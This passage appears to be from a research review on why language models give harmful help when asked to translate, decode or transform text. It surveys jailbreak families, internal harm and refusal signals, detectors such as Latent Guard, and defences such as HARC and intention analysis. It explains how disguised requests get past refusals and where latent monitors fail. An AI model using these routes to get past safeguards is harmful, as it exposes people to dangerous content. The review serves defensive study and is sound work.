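Treating the supplied text only as material to process gives no protection when that text already contains the harmful content, as in Chu and colleagues' translation task. The more faithfully a model translates a burglar's manual, the more of the manual's content appears in the output.

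Separating instructions from supplied material more strictly should make a model less likely to act on a question or command buried in a document, but it doesn't lead the model to examine what the document contains. Training a model to look for requests inside supplied material could make it refuse to translate a question that a moderator needs to read, or answer the question when the user wanted only a translation.

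### How far the labels support this

Part of the link between engagement and harmful help comes from the labelling rules. A reply that merely identifies a request while translating it does not count as harmful help unless it also gives usable advice. Role play and hypothetical stories usually count as answering the target task, so harmful advice in those forms counts as engagement. The same judge also assigned all the labels, and if it saw detailed harmful advice, it would probably conclude that the model had understood the request.

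The shift rate is not an independent finding either, because the judge labelled every unblocked reply without operative understanding as a shift. GPT-4o's 89 shifted replies could therefore include misreadings and vague refusals as well as translations. A bare "I can't help with that" counts as understanding when it answers a plain English request, because the request was clear, but when it answers a request in Toki Pona it counts as a failure to identify the task, and therefore as a shift.

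Such choices can change the results considerably. Jiang and colleagues translated GPT-4o's replies to the Zulu requests into English and judged them again under the English rules. The share of replies in which the model seemed to recognise the task rose from 51.4% to 96.2%. Sonnet's share fell from 88.6% to 78.1%. Machine translation may have altered some replies, so the rules may not explain the whole difference, but comparisons between languages need caution.

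Two of the researchers independently labelled the Toki Pona replies. They agreed on whether a reply showed operative understanding in 74.3% to 81.9% of cases, depending on the model. Much of that agreement came from replies in which neither found it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from only 0.29 to 0.63. For Qwen, one researcher found operative understanding in 24.8% of replies, the other in 6.7%, and the judge in 41.0%.

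The readers also found fewer harmful replies than the judge did. For Gemini, the judge counted 59, at least one reader counted 43, and both readers agreed on 27. The readers were also more doubtful that models recognised a request while translating it. In a set of 293 Toki Pona replies where the judge marked the request as recognised, both readers agreed on only 39.

The evidence for GPT-4o's low engagement in Toki Pona is stronger. Both readers found operative understanding in 8 of its 105 replies, and at least one found it in 28. The judge's count of 16 falls between these. No human readers independently checked the cipher replies in this way, so the figure of 101 depends on the judge and its rules.

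## Recognising harm without refusing

GPT-4o often understood Jiang and colleagues' formal-logic tasks and still gave harmful help. A model that does this may have missed the harm, or recognised it and complied anyway. Developers need to know which, because the first problem calls for better detection and the second for a stronger tendency to refuse. In translation, a model may also recognise the harm and comply because its developer permits it to process such texts.

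### Telling a model to check first

To look for harm that models miss, Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, using three versions of the prompt. One only asked for the translation, another told the model not to carry out a safety check, and the third told it to do one first. Two people labelled each response as harmful or harmless.

With the instruction to check, the harmful response rate was below 0.05 for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 1 without the instruction to 0.277 with it, or 26 of the 94 texts. Telling models to skip the check made little difference to most of them, so they may not have been checking anyway, but GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose by 0.234. It may have been screening some texts by default, or it may have taken the instruction to skip the check as permission.

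Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can distinguish harmful from harmless content but do not always use this ability, which makes them "unwitting accomplices". The researchers also found that each model's response matched its own judgment of the text in more than 93.5% of cases, so models generally refused texts they had flagged as harmful and translated the rest.

However, the instruction to check may have increased refusals just by signalling that someone wants unsafe texts declined. A human translator whose manager says "check this is acceptable before you start" will probably turn down more doubtful jobs without getting any better at spotting hatred. As in Chu and colleagues' main experiment, there were no harmless texts to show whether a model was refusing everything. The match between verdicts and actions doesn't rule this out either, because a model that flags and refuses every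 text is also consistent.

### Better judgement or a lower threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make difficult judgements, separates these two explanations. It uses the shares of harmful requests (H) and harmless requests (F) that a model refuses. A function called z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

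discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. A lower c means the model is more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, giving a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. After a new instruction, it refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 50% of the harmless ones. Its d′ is still about 2, but c has fallen to about −1. A researcher who tested only harmful requests would see harmful replies drop from 16% to 2% and might wrongly conclude that the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

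Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They kept the users' requests the same and changed the system message, which set priorities such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. The average criterion was 0.553 with messages that favoured answering and 0.302 with messages that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the latter for all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. Making the messages more explicit lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ changed little, from 2.36 to 2.41.

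An explicit instruction to check could therefore have made the models in Chu and colleagues' experiment more likely to refuse without improving their judgement. But Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated these figures from direct requests, not translations, and they tested the three proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their measures are also based on refusals, so a model that recognised the harm but did not refuse would count as failing to discriminate. Adding harmless texts to Chu and colleagues' experiment would give a clearer answer. If the instruction to check led models to refuse the hateful texts but still translate the harmless ones, this would show that they can tell the two apart and that the instruction made them use that ability.

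### Recovering the intent and answering anyway

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, measured recognition separately from refusal. Their benchmark, RiskCueBench, has 120 high-risk intents, in categories such as sabotage and identity deception, and 40 controls. The researchers wrote each high-risk intent in four ways, varying how specific the wording was and whether it included an explicit warning about risk. With the controls, this made 640 prompts.

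Wang and colleagues gave every prompt to each of 25 models twice, producing 32,000 outputs. In one pass, the model had to identify the request's action, object, goal, context and format. In the other, it replied as an ordinary assistant. They scored the identification task from 0 to 4 and counted 3 or more as successfully recovering the intent. They then compared refusals of the general and specific versions of the same intent, without the explicit warning.

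| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Change in refusal rate with specific wording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,000 | −0.164 | −0.28 to −0.06 |
| Intent recovered from both versions | 2,335 | −0.175 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Every part recovered from both versions | 766 | −0.064 | −0.19 to 0.00 |

The drop in refusals was slightly larger after the researchers removed the pairs in which a model had failed to recover the intent, which suggests that models did not refuse less because specific wording obscured it. Under the strictest standard, the drop was much smaller and statistically inconclusive, so the result may not hold for models that fully understand a request. Explicit warnings did not reliably raise the refusal rate. In the general versions, the rate fell by 0.098 with a warning, although the interval included zero.

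Model families varied widely around the average. With specific wording, the refusal rate fell by 0.70 for Google's Gemma and 0.28 for Qwen, but hardly changed for Llama, Mistral or OpenAI's open models. An unchanged rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because the model may be refusing neither version.

When models switched from refusing to answering, the whole style of the reply usually changed. In 451 such pairs, the share of replies with refusal language fell from 88.5% to 0.2%, while the share with language about carrying out a task rose from 23.5% to 84.7%. The models seem to have changed how they framed the response, rather than just refusing more softly.

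The benchmark varies how specific a request is, but not whether it asks for a transformation. Its prompts are deliberately abstract. One asks the model to evaluate whether a request to obtain restricted records should count as risky, and a sensible answer need not be dangerous. Unsafe cooperation rose by 0.107 with specific wording, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

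The labels, which language models produced, add more uncertainty. When people checked 400 records, agreement was good on whether a model had recovered the intent (kappa 0.743), moderate on refusal (0.567) and weak on the overall safety score (0.266). Wang and colleagues chose a sample with many borderline cases, so agreement on the full set may be better.

The models identified the intent when a prompt told them to, in a separate exchange from their replies as assistants. This shows that they could recognise the intent, and Chu and colleagues' safety check may show the same for hateful texts. But even if intent recovery were labelled perfectly, it wouldn't show that the models had recognised the intent when they gave the unsafe reply.

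*Recoverable but Unused* (2026), a study of unfamiliar scripts, comes closer to decoding. It tested ten models on harmful requests in forms that included Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Even when they could recover a request's meaning, models refused only 18.0% of the time, compared with 8.1% otherwise. Most of the unrefused replies were still harmless. Of 12,000 replies, 548 were on topic, and only 116 of those contained specific harmful content.

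In the same study, models that engaged more with harmless Arabizi also refused more harmful Arabizi, with a correlation of 0.96 across the ten models. Refusal therefore seems to improve with reading ability, at least for this script. This is more encouraging than Wei and colleagues' 2023 result, in which GPT-4 could follow encoded requests before it had learned to refuse them.

The subject of a request also affects whether recognition leads to refusal. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance, a model correctly identified a harm but still gave guidance that could contribute to it. These were direct requests. Surveillance is also harder to judge, because a model can describe a camera system as a threat to civil liberties and still reasonably help to design a lawful one.

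### Reading a direction inside a model

All these studies infer recognition from what a model writes. Researchers can also examine its internal state before it writes anything. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. To look for a sign of harmfulness, researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model. They record the activations at one layer and one position in the prompt, then average each set. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

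v = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests), scaled to length 1

The reading for a new request is the projection of its activation onto v. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 5) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a v of (0.6, −0.8). A new request with the activation (5, 0) then has a reading of 3, and one with (0, 5) has a reading of −4. The first request has the higher reading, so it looks more like the harmful set. Dividing a reading by the activation's own length gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

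A high reading along a direction shows that a request resembles the harmful examples, but those examples may have differed from the harmless ones in topic or punctuation as well as harm. Researchers therefore also steer the model, adding the direction to its activations for a harmless request, and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction that earlier research had connected with refusal also represented harm, as many people assumed. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that chat software adds.

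Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so their mistakes are more useful for distinguishing recognition of harm from refusal. When a model had accepted a harmful request, its internal representation of the request at the end of the instruction looked more like those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the representation looked more like those of harmless requests that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that a model had refused showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues interpret the earlier position as encoding harmfulness and the later one as encoding the decision to refuse. In their slides, the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they are almost unrelated.

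Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to distinguish their effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

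This is good evidence that the directions differ, but the second result is weaker than it looks. A reader commenting on an online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may simply prompt words with a negative meaning, which is shallower than deciding to decline. If so, steering towards refusal would favour "No" whatever the model judged about the cake, and could hide a change in that judgement.

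For some jailbreak prompts, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal was weak. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model still recognised the request as harmful but did not refuse it. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On prompts that used persuasion to jailbreak Alibaba's Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta.

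Later work makes that interpretation less certain. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the measurements on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They confirmed that the two positions carry different signals, and that the signal at the end of the instruction is largely independent of whether a particular model refuses. They then tested Latent Guard on 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming.

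For a fair comparison, Mishra and colleagues set each detector to flag as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. Latent Guard then caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the model's refusals caught 32%. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt, not the model's activations, caught 24%. If the model robustly recognised harm but failed to act on it, a detector that read this recognition from the activations should have caught more than the refusals did. Latent Guard may be picking up something closer to harmful-sounding vocabulary at the end of the instruction.

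Readings at the end of the prompt caught more, at 44%, but they tracked each model's own decision about whether to refuse. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, which also accounted for some of the improvement. In an audit of 135 replies that contained no such phrase, all to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals in different words. Zhao and colleagues also used stock phrases, so their models may have refused some of the harmful requests they seemed to accept.

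Where researchers read the harm direction also affects the result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that, in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained the readings. Two equally harmful requests could therefore get different readings because one ends with a question mark and the other with a noun. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, so a direction estimated from questions about weapons may be a poor guide to hateful text.

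Another kind of experiment supports the idea that recognising harm and producing it are partly separate abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning the parts of a model that were most involved in writing harmful responses. The model then wrote far fewer of them, but it could still detect harmful requests, explain why they were harmful and refuse them. This doesn't show whether a model has recognised the harm on a particular occasion when it complies.

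### HARC and the signal during the reply

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended these measurements from the prompt to the reply. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to estimate separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the prompt and the reply. For the reply, they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens. Their main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

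Successful jailbreaks from three families had different effects on the harmfulness and refusal signals measured in the prompt. Giving the model a persona left the harmfulness signal strong but weakened the refusal signal, which is consistent with the model detecting the harm and complying anyway. Rewording the request weakened the harmfulness signal, which is consistent with the model failing to detect the harm. The refusal signal was strong for these reworded requests, yet the attacks succeeded, so a strong refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal. Disguising the request as computer code weakened both signals, and the prompts looked much like harmless ones. On this evidence, neither explanation accounts for every jailbreak.

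Once the model began its reply, both signals were strong for personas and reworded requests and moderate for code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt. A simpler reading is that the signal for harmfulness reflects a difference between harmful and harmless text. They estimated the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so a new harmful reply would be likely to resemble the harmful set whether or not the model recognised the harm.

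HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that uses these signals. (Other training methods belong to the wider question of how to make models look past the task.) Let p_harm and p_refuse be the cosine readings on the two directions, and let m be a target level. Training tries to reduce these two quantities:

loss for a harmful request = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

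loss for a harmless request = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse)

If m were 0.5, a harmful request with readings of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal would have a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal, so training would strengthen that signal. A harmless request has no loss when neither reading is above zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same formulas to the reply, so that harm can still trigger a refusal if the model missed it in the prompt. Another term trains the model on written refusals, and a further one keeps its replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model. Because training changes the activations, the researchers re-estimate the directions every 200 steps.

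They compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The table shows attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o, and refusal rates on two over-refusal tests, XSTest and CoCoNot.

| Model | Average of four jailbreaks | Code disguise only | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
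| Llama 3.1, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC greatly reduced harmful help without the rise in over-refusal that ordinary fine-tuning caused, and average scores for general ability hardly changed. The harm and refusal signals may not explain all of the difference in over-refusal, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked HARC's term for keeping harmless replies close to the original. Training on the prompt alone or the reply alone reduced harmful help by similar amounts, but training on both gave the lowest over-refusal.

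HARC was least effective against requests disguised as code, lowering their success rate by only 6 to 8 percentage points in these models, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, and the models showed little sign of one for these requests. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, HARC reduced the success rate of code disguises from 68.8% to 24.2%, and that of the other three jailbreaks to below 1%. The researchers did not test attackers who know how HARC works and adapt to it.

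### Applying the results to translation and decoding

None of these experiments directly shows that a model translating a hateful text recognises the hatred internally and translates it anyway, so this remains an inference. Only Chu and colleagues' safety check used an ordinary transformation request, and it did not measure the model's internal state. The requests written in other scripts or disguised using code resemble decode-and-answer requests. RiskCueBench, *Unpredictable Safety* and the measurements by Zhao and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues did not use transformation requests as such.

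That inference needs caution. The harmfulness reading is taken at the end of the user's instruction, which in a translation request is often the end of the pasted text, so it might reflect the document, the task or just the document's final word. A strong harm signal without a refusal also may not be a failure. If a moderator asks for a translation of a threat, the model should translate it under OpenAI's rule on transformations, even if it recognises the harm.

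Training that ties harm to refusal has the same difficulty. An accurate translation of a hateful text is also hateful, so HARC's readings from the reply could lead a model to refuse whether the hatred came from the user or from the model. Chua and colleagues' tests of over-refusal do not show whether this happens. XSTest, for instance, checks whether a model refuses safe requests that look dangerous, whereas the moderator's request is legitimate but contains harmful text.

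A more direct experiment would use the same hateful texts, and matching harmless ones, in three separate tasks. Researchers could ask a model to translate each text, judge whether it is harmful, or write something similar, and measure the harmfulness and refusal signals each time. If the harmfulness signal were equally strong in all three tasks but the refusal signal weakened for translation, the model would be recognising the harm and translating anyway. If the harmfulness signal itself weakened for translation, the task would be interfering with the model's recognition of the harm.

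## Training and prompting models to look past the task

A developer can try to change how a model responds without knowing whether a task hides the harm from the model or only weakens its tendency to refuse. One approach makes the model state what the user wants before it answers. Others change the training so that the purpose of a request matters more than its form. Most of these methods target disguised requests for new content, such as requests to decode a question and answer it. Few tests of these methods include a plain request to translate or summarise a harmful text.

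### Stating the intent before answering

Chu and colleagues told the model to check a text first and give a verdict on it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, had the model describe the request instead. In the first of two turns, the model states the essential intention behind the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and the law, but does not answer it. In the second, it is given that description, told to follow its safety rules strictly, and asked to answer the message.

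They tried this on eight models, mainly against role play, invented scenarios and computer-generated jailbreaks. In the five models most vulnerable without it, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.79%. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers to ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model. It preferred Llama 3's answers 69.6% of the time, down from 78.8%, while the rate for Llama 2 stayed the same. The smaller Vicuna model's time per prompt rose from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds.

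Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on harmful requests in cipher and in ten languages, and report that intention analysis made it safer in both cases. They scored these replies by looking for refusal phrases and reported results only for harmful requests, so GPT-3.5 may have become more likely to refuse any request in cipher, harmful or not.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) shows why such a test needs harmless requests too. Four models refused 91% to 99% of harmful requests written with look-alike characters, which made them seem about equally safe. Their refusal rates for harmless requests written the same way varied much more, so some models were reacting to the unusual characters more than others.

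It is also unclear whether intention analysis works because of the description. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random tokens, the attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks stayed below 10%, much lower than without the method. They credit the two-turn format, but the prompts still included the reminder to follow the safety rules, which may have made the models more likely to refuse any request. MPT-30B, an open model, described the request nearly every time but still gave harmful replies to 19.3% of the prompts in one set.

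A user's text can also disrupt the analysis. In *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), a one-turn version of intention analysis did poorly against complex jailbreaks, partly because the text to be analysed contained instructions that replaced the original ones. Zverev and colleagues measured this confusion between instructions and data.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, based their defense on the model's answer, which a user controls less directly than the prompt. The model first answers the prompt as usual. If it does not refuse, a second model reads only the answer and guesses the request that led to it, choosing the most harmful guess if several fit. This step is the "backtranslation" of the title, although it does not translate between languages. The first model then receives the guess as a new prompt. If it refuses, the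 user gets a refusal, and otherwise the user gets the original answer.

A bad guess could block a harmless request, so the method checks how well the guess explains the first N tokens of the answer:

fit = (1 ÷ N) × sum of log P(each token, given the guessed request and the tokens before it)

If the fit is −2 or lower, the system discards the guess and returns the original answer. On harmless prompts, Vicuna's average quality score was 6.80 out of 10 with no defence, 6.11 with backtranslation alone, and 6.34 with backtranslation and this check.

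Wang and colleagues tested the method on 50 harmful requests. Against a program that rewrites a prompt until it works, the method raised the share of failed attacks from 36% to 88% for GPT-3.5 and from 8% to 94% for Vicuna. When the program could refine its prompts against the defence, the share was 76% for GPT-3.5 and 56% for Vicuna. The scoring was lenient, because an attack counted as successful only if a judge gave the response 10 on a harm scale of 1 to 10. With the defence, answering a harmless prompt took about twice as long, or 20% longer if the model stopped its second answer after 20 tokens.

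Backtranslation could work well for some decode-and-answer requests. If a user asks in cipher where the sun rises and the model replies "The sun rises in the east", the second model can guess the question without reading the cipher. If the reply is also in cipher, the second model would have to decode it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be able to.

Translation poses a different problem, because the translation of a threatening message is itself a threat. A model that sees only the answer would probably guess that the user asked for a threat. That guess fits the answer well, so the check would not remove it, and the recipient of the threat could be refused a translation.

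In *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model first reduces the user's prompt to one or more short statements of what the user wants, ignoring stories and formatting. It then receives each statement as a separate request, with a short prefix in front. Chen and colleagues tested 50 candidate prefixes and chose the one that led to the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping answers to harmless ones useful. If the model refuses any of the statements, the system refuses the whole prompt. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt.

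The table compares SAID with intention analysis. Each cell gives the result with no defence, then with intention analysis, then with SAID. Harm is the average score over six kinds of jailbreak, from 1 (safe) to 5, and quality is the average score on ordinary questions, also from 1 to 5. Time is relative to the undefended model.

| Model | Harm | Quality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4.34 / 1.06 / 1.05 | 3.84 / 3.33 / 3.76 | 1 / 2.21 / 1.32 |
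| Vicuna 13B | 3.05 / 1.00 / 1.03 | 4.01 / 3.61 / 3.97 | 1 / 1.96 / 1.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.55 / 1.00 / 1.03 | 4.06 / 2.41 / 4.00 | 1 / 2.31 / 1.04 |
| Guanaco 13B | 4.16 / 2.26 / 1.27 | 3.66 / 3.28 / 3.39 | 1 / 2.40 / 1.24 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, intention analysis made Llama 2's answers much worse, although Zhang and colleagues had found no loss for the same model. The two teams used different questions and judges. Chen and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, and they may not have set it up as well.

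None of the six jailbreaks was a cipher or a translation request. SAID could also have trouble with long documents, because it splits prompts of more than 500 tokens and describes each part separately. If a user pastes in a long news report about burglaries and asks for a summary, most parts won't include that instruction. The model could then wrongly describe the burglars' methods as something the user wants to know, and one such error is enough for a refusal.

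### Training on intent

Prompting relies on a model's existing ability to describe what a user wants. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) used human-written descriptions to improve that ability. They trained classifiers, which label requests as safe or harmful, rather than chat models.

Annotators reviewed 1,275 prompts that earlier classifiers had found difficult. For each one, they wrote a sentence about the user's goal and judged whether the request was harmful. They agreed only moderately on harm (kappa = 0.55), so even people often can't tell a user's purpose from the prompt alone.

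The simplest classifier learned to write the goal and then the label, as the annotators had. Another used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = correct format × correct label × suitable length × faithful goal

Because the terms are multiplied, the model earns nothing for a wrong label, however good its description is, and less for a correct label if the description misses what the user wanted.

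Averaged over five tests, Llama 3.1 had an F1 score of 0.749 before training and 0.792 after learning to imitate the annotations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.818 when the reward covered only the format and the label, and to 0.836 with the full reward, which also covered whether the goal was faithful. This last gain is fairly small, and the 95% intervals for the two reinforcement-learning versions overlap slightly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training. The full reward helped most on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, where the score rose from 0.685 to 0.743. It also raised the score on the over-refusal test XSTest from 0.904 to 0.958, but lowered the scores on two of the other tests.

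Ferrao and colleagues found that a classifier can describe a request's goal correctly and still mislabel the request. They looked at 71 harmless requests that the simplest classifier had flagged and the fully rewarded one had not. In six, the two classifiers described the goal in very similar words but gave opposite labels. The researchers conclude that surface keywords can override a model's own description. For example, a classifier might write that a user wants to close a frozen program, then flag the request because it contains the word "kill". Six cases is a small number, though a count based on shared words would miss descriptions that matched only in meaning.

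This is a reason not to treat a stated intent as proof that the model used it. About 30% of the simplest classifier's errors also remained after every kind of training that Ferrao and colleagues compared in detail. Many of these errors involved requests with both good and bad uses, or harmless requests that contained alarming words.

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer users. Its training data pairs each disguised request with the plain request behind it. The model learns to write out the plain request first, then answer or refuse as it would have if the user had sent that version. One version of the method improved safety and reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, from 25.7% to 17.4%. Every other defence in the comparison that improved safety increased over-refusal.

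This training is better suited to decode-and-answer requests, which disguise a plain request, than to ordinary translation, where the user has usually asked for exactly what they want.

### Safety examples for more tasks and languages

If safety training fails on translation because it contains too few translation examples, developers can add more. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues tested this in *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. None of the three complied with any harmful requests for ordinary writing, but GPT-4o mini completed 91.8% of the harmful translation requests, Llama 29.4% and Gemini 14.3%.

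Jan and colleagues then collected 2,020 safety examples covering writing, coding, translation and classification. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless translations, as a company adapting it for translation might. In some runs they added 200 safety examples, either from an existing collection of writing requests or from the new one.

| Model | Harmful translations completed, no safety examples | With writing examples | With examples from four tasks | Harmless requests answered, before and after adding the four-task examples |
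|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 57.1% | 6.1% | 97.6% → 96.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.2% | 18.4% | 0% | 95.2% → 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 98% | 35% | 96% → 95% |

Llama gained nothing from the writing examples but improved greatly with the broader set, as mismatched generalization would predict. GPT-4o mini and Llama lost about one percentage point of helpfulness, and Gemini lost more than 12. The real losses could be larger, because the harmless requests came from the same ordinary translation data as the fine-tuning and would rarely look dangerous. The test, like Chu and colleagues' study, counts every faithful translation of a harmful text as a failure.

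Fu and colleagues trained models on refusals to process harmful documents, comparing refusals taken from one task with refusals spread over five. With 500 refusals, Llama 2 corrected capital letters in 75% of harmful documents when the refusals came from one task and 30% when they were spread over five. It still summarised 96% of ordinary news articles, but the share of harmless documents it summarised from a safety collection fell from 93% to 87%. The original Llama model, which already refused many harmless documents, refused even more.

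Developers can't write safety examples for every language and task. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for a way to make training in English, Chinese and Korean carry over to other languages. In a model's early and late layers, activations for different questions in the same language tend to cluster together. In the middle layers, a question has similar activations whichever language it is in. Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of clustering in each layer and chose the one where meaning dominated most:

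chosen layer = the layer with the largest value of (clustering by meaning − clustering by language)

They trained a small classifier to judge from that layer whether a request was harmful, then trained the main model to use the classifier's output when it replied. For Llama 3.1, the average attack success rate over ten languages fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. In Swahili, which the safety training did not include, it fell from 52% to 12%. The choice of layer mattered. When the classifier read the last layer instead, the average was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% from the best ordinary training method. Scores for knowledge, maths and conversation did not fall overall, but those tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

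The classifier depends on how well the model understands the language. Across the Qwen 2.5 models, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general ability in Swahili and then levelled off. With LASA, attacks written in emoji succeeded 3% of the time when the emoji closely matched a written request and 11% of the time when the model had to infer the meaning in several steps. A cipher may be more like the second case, since a model has to work out the message letter by letter.

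### Reasoning about the rules before answering

A model that reasons in writing can use that reasoning to look past the task. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI first gives a model the relevant safety rules and has it reason about prompts. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same kind of reasoning from memory. During later reinforcement learning, a judge model given the rules rewards replies that follow them.

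Decoding a request in writing can expose its harm because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose the prompt contains "Zkhuh grhv wkh vxq ulvh?" and the model writes "Where does the sun rise?" in its reasoning. Its input then includes the question in plain English, the form that safety training covers best. If the question were harmful, the model could decline before the user saw any of the answer. A model that answers without first writing out the decoded text never has the plain wording in its input. OpenAI's example of o1 decoding a request and then declining follows this pattern.

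An experiment in *Recoverable but Unused* supports this explanation, although it used two turns instead of private reasoning. Models first rewrote harmful requests from Latin letters into the language's usual script, then received their rewritten version as a new request. For requests written in ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Indian languages in Latin letters, this procedure raised the refusal rate of Google's small Gemma 3 model from 34% to 86%. The model refused every one of these requests when they were in the usual script from the start.

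The gains were only 6 to 10 percentage points on three models for Arabizi, which has no standard spelling. At most 2% of the replies contained specific harmful content, but some of this safety came from models misreading a harmful word as a harmless one and answering the harmless version. That part might disappear as models get better at Arabizi.

Refusing is sometimes wrong even when decoding reveals harmful content. Reasoning about written rules helps here because the rules can distinguish between changing the form of a user's text and adding to it. Training that simply pairs harmful documents with refusals doesn't teach this distinction. The model still has to apply the rule correctly, and earlier training may interfere. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model they started from.

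### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods rely on inferring what the user wants, but sometimes the prompt doesn't contain that information. A locksmith, a novelist or a burglar could send the same request to summarise a burglar's manual. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that focuses on the safety of the answer instead. The reward penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and gives credit for helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safe alternative.

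The model therefore has options between full compliance and refusal. It could tell any of those three people that the manual covers locks, windows and alarms, but leave out the steps. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with the older o3, which had learned to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

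Safe completions work better for summaries than for translations, because a summary always leaves something out, while a translation should be complete. If a model omits something from a translation or a decoded message, it should at least tell the user.

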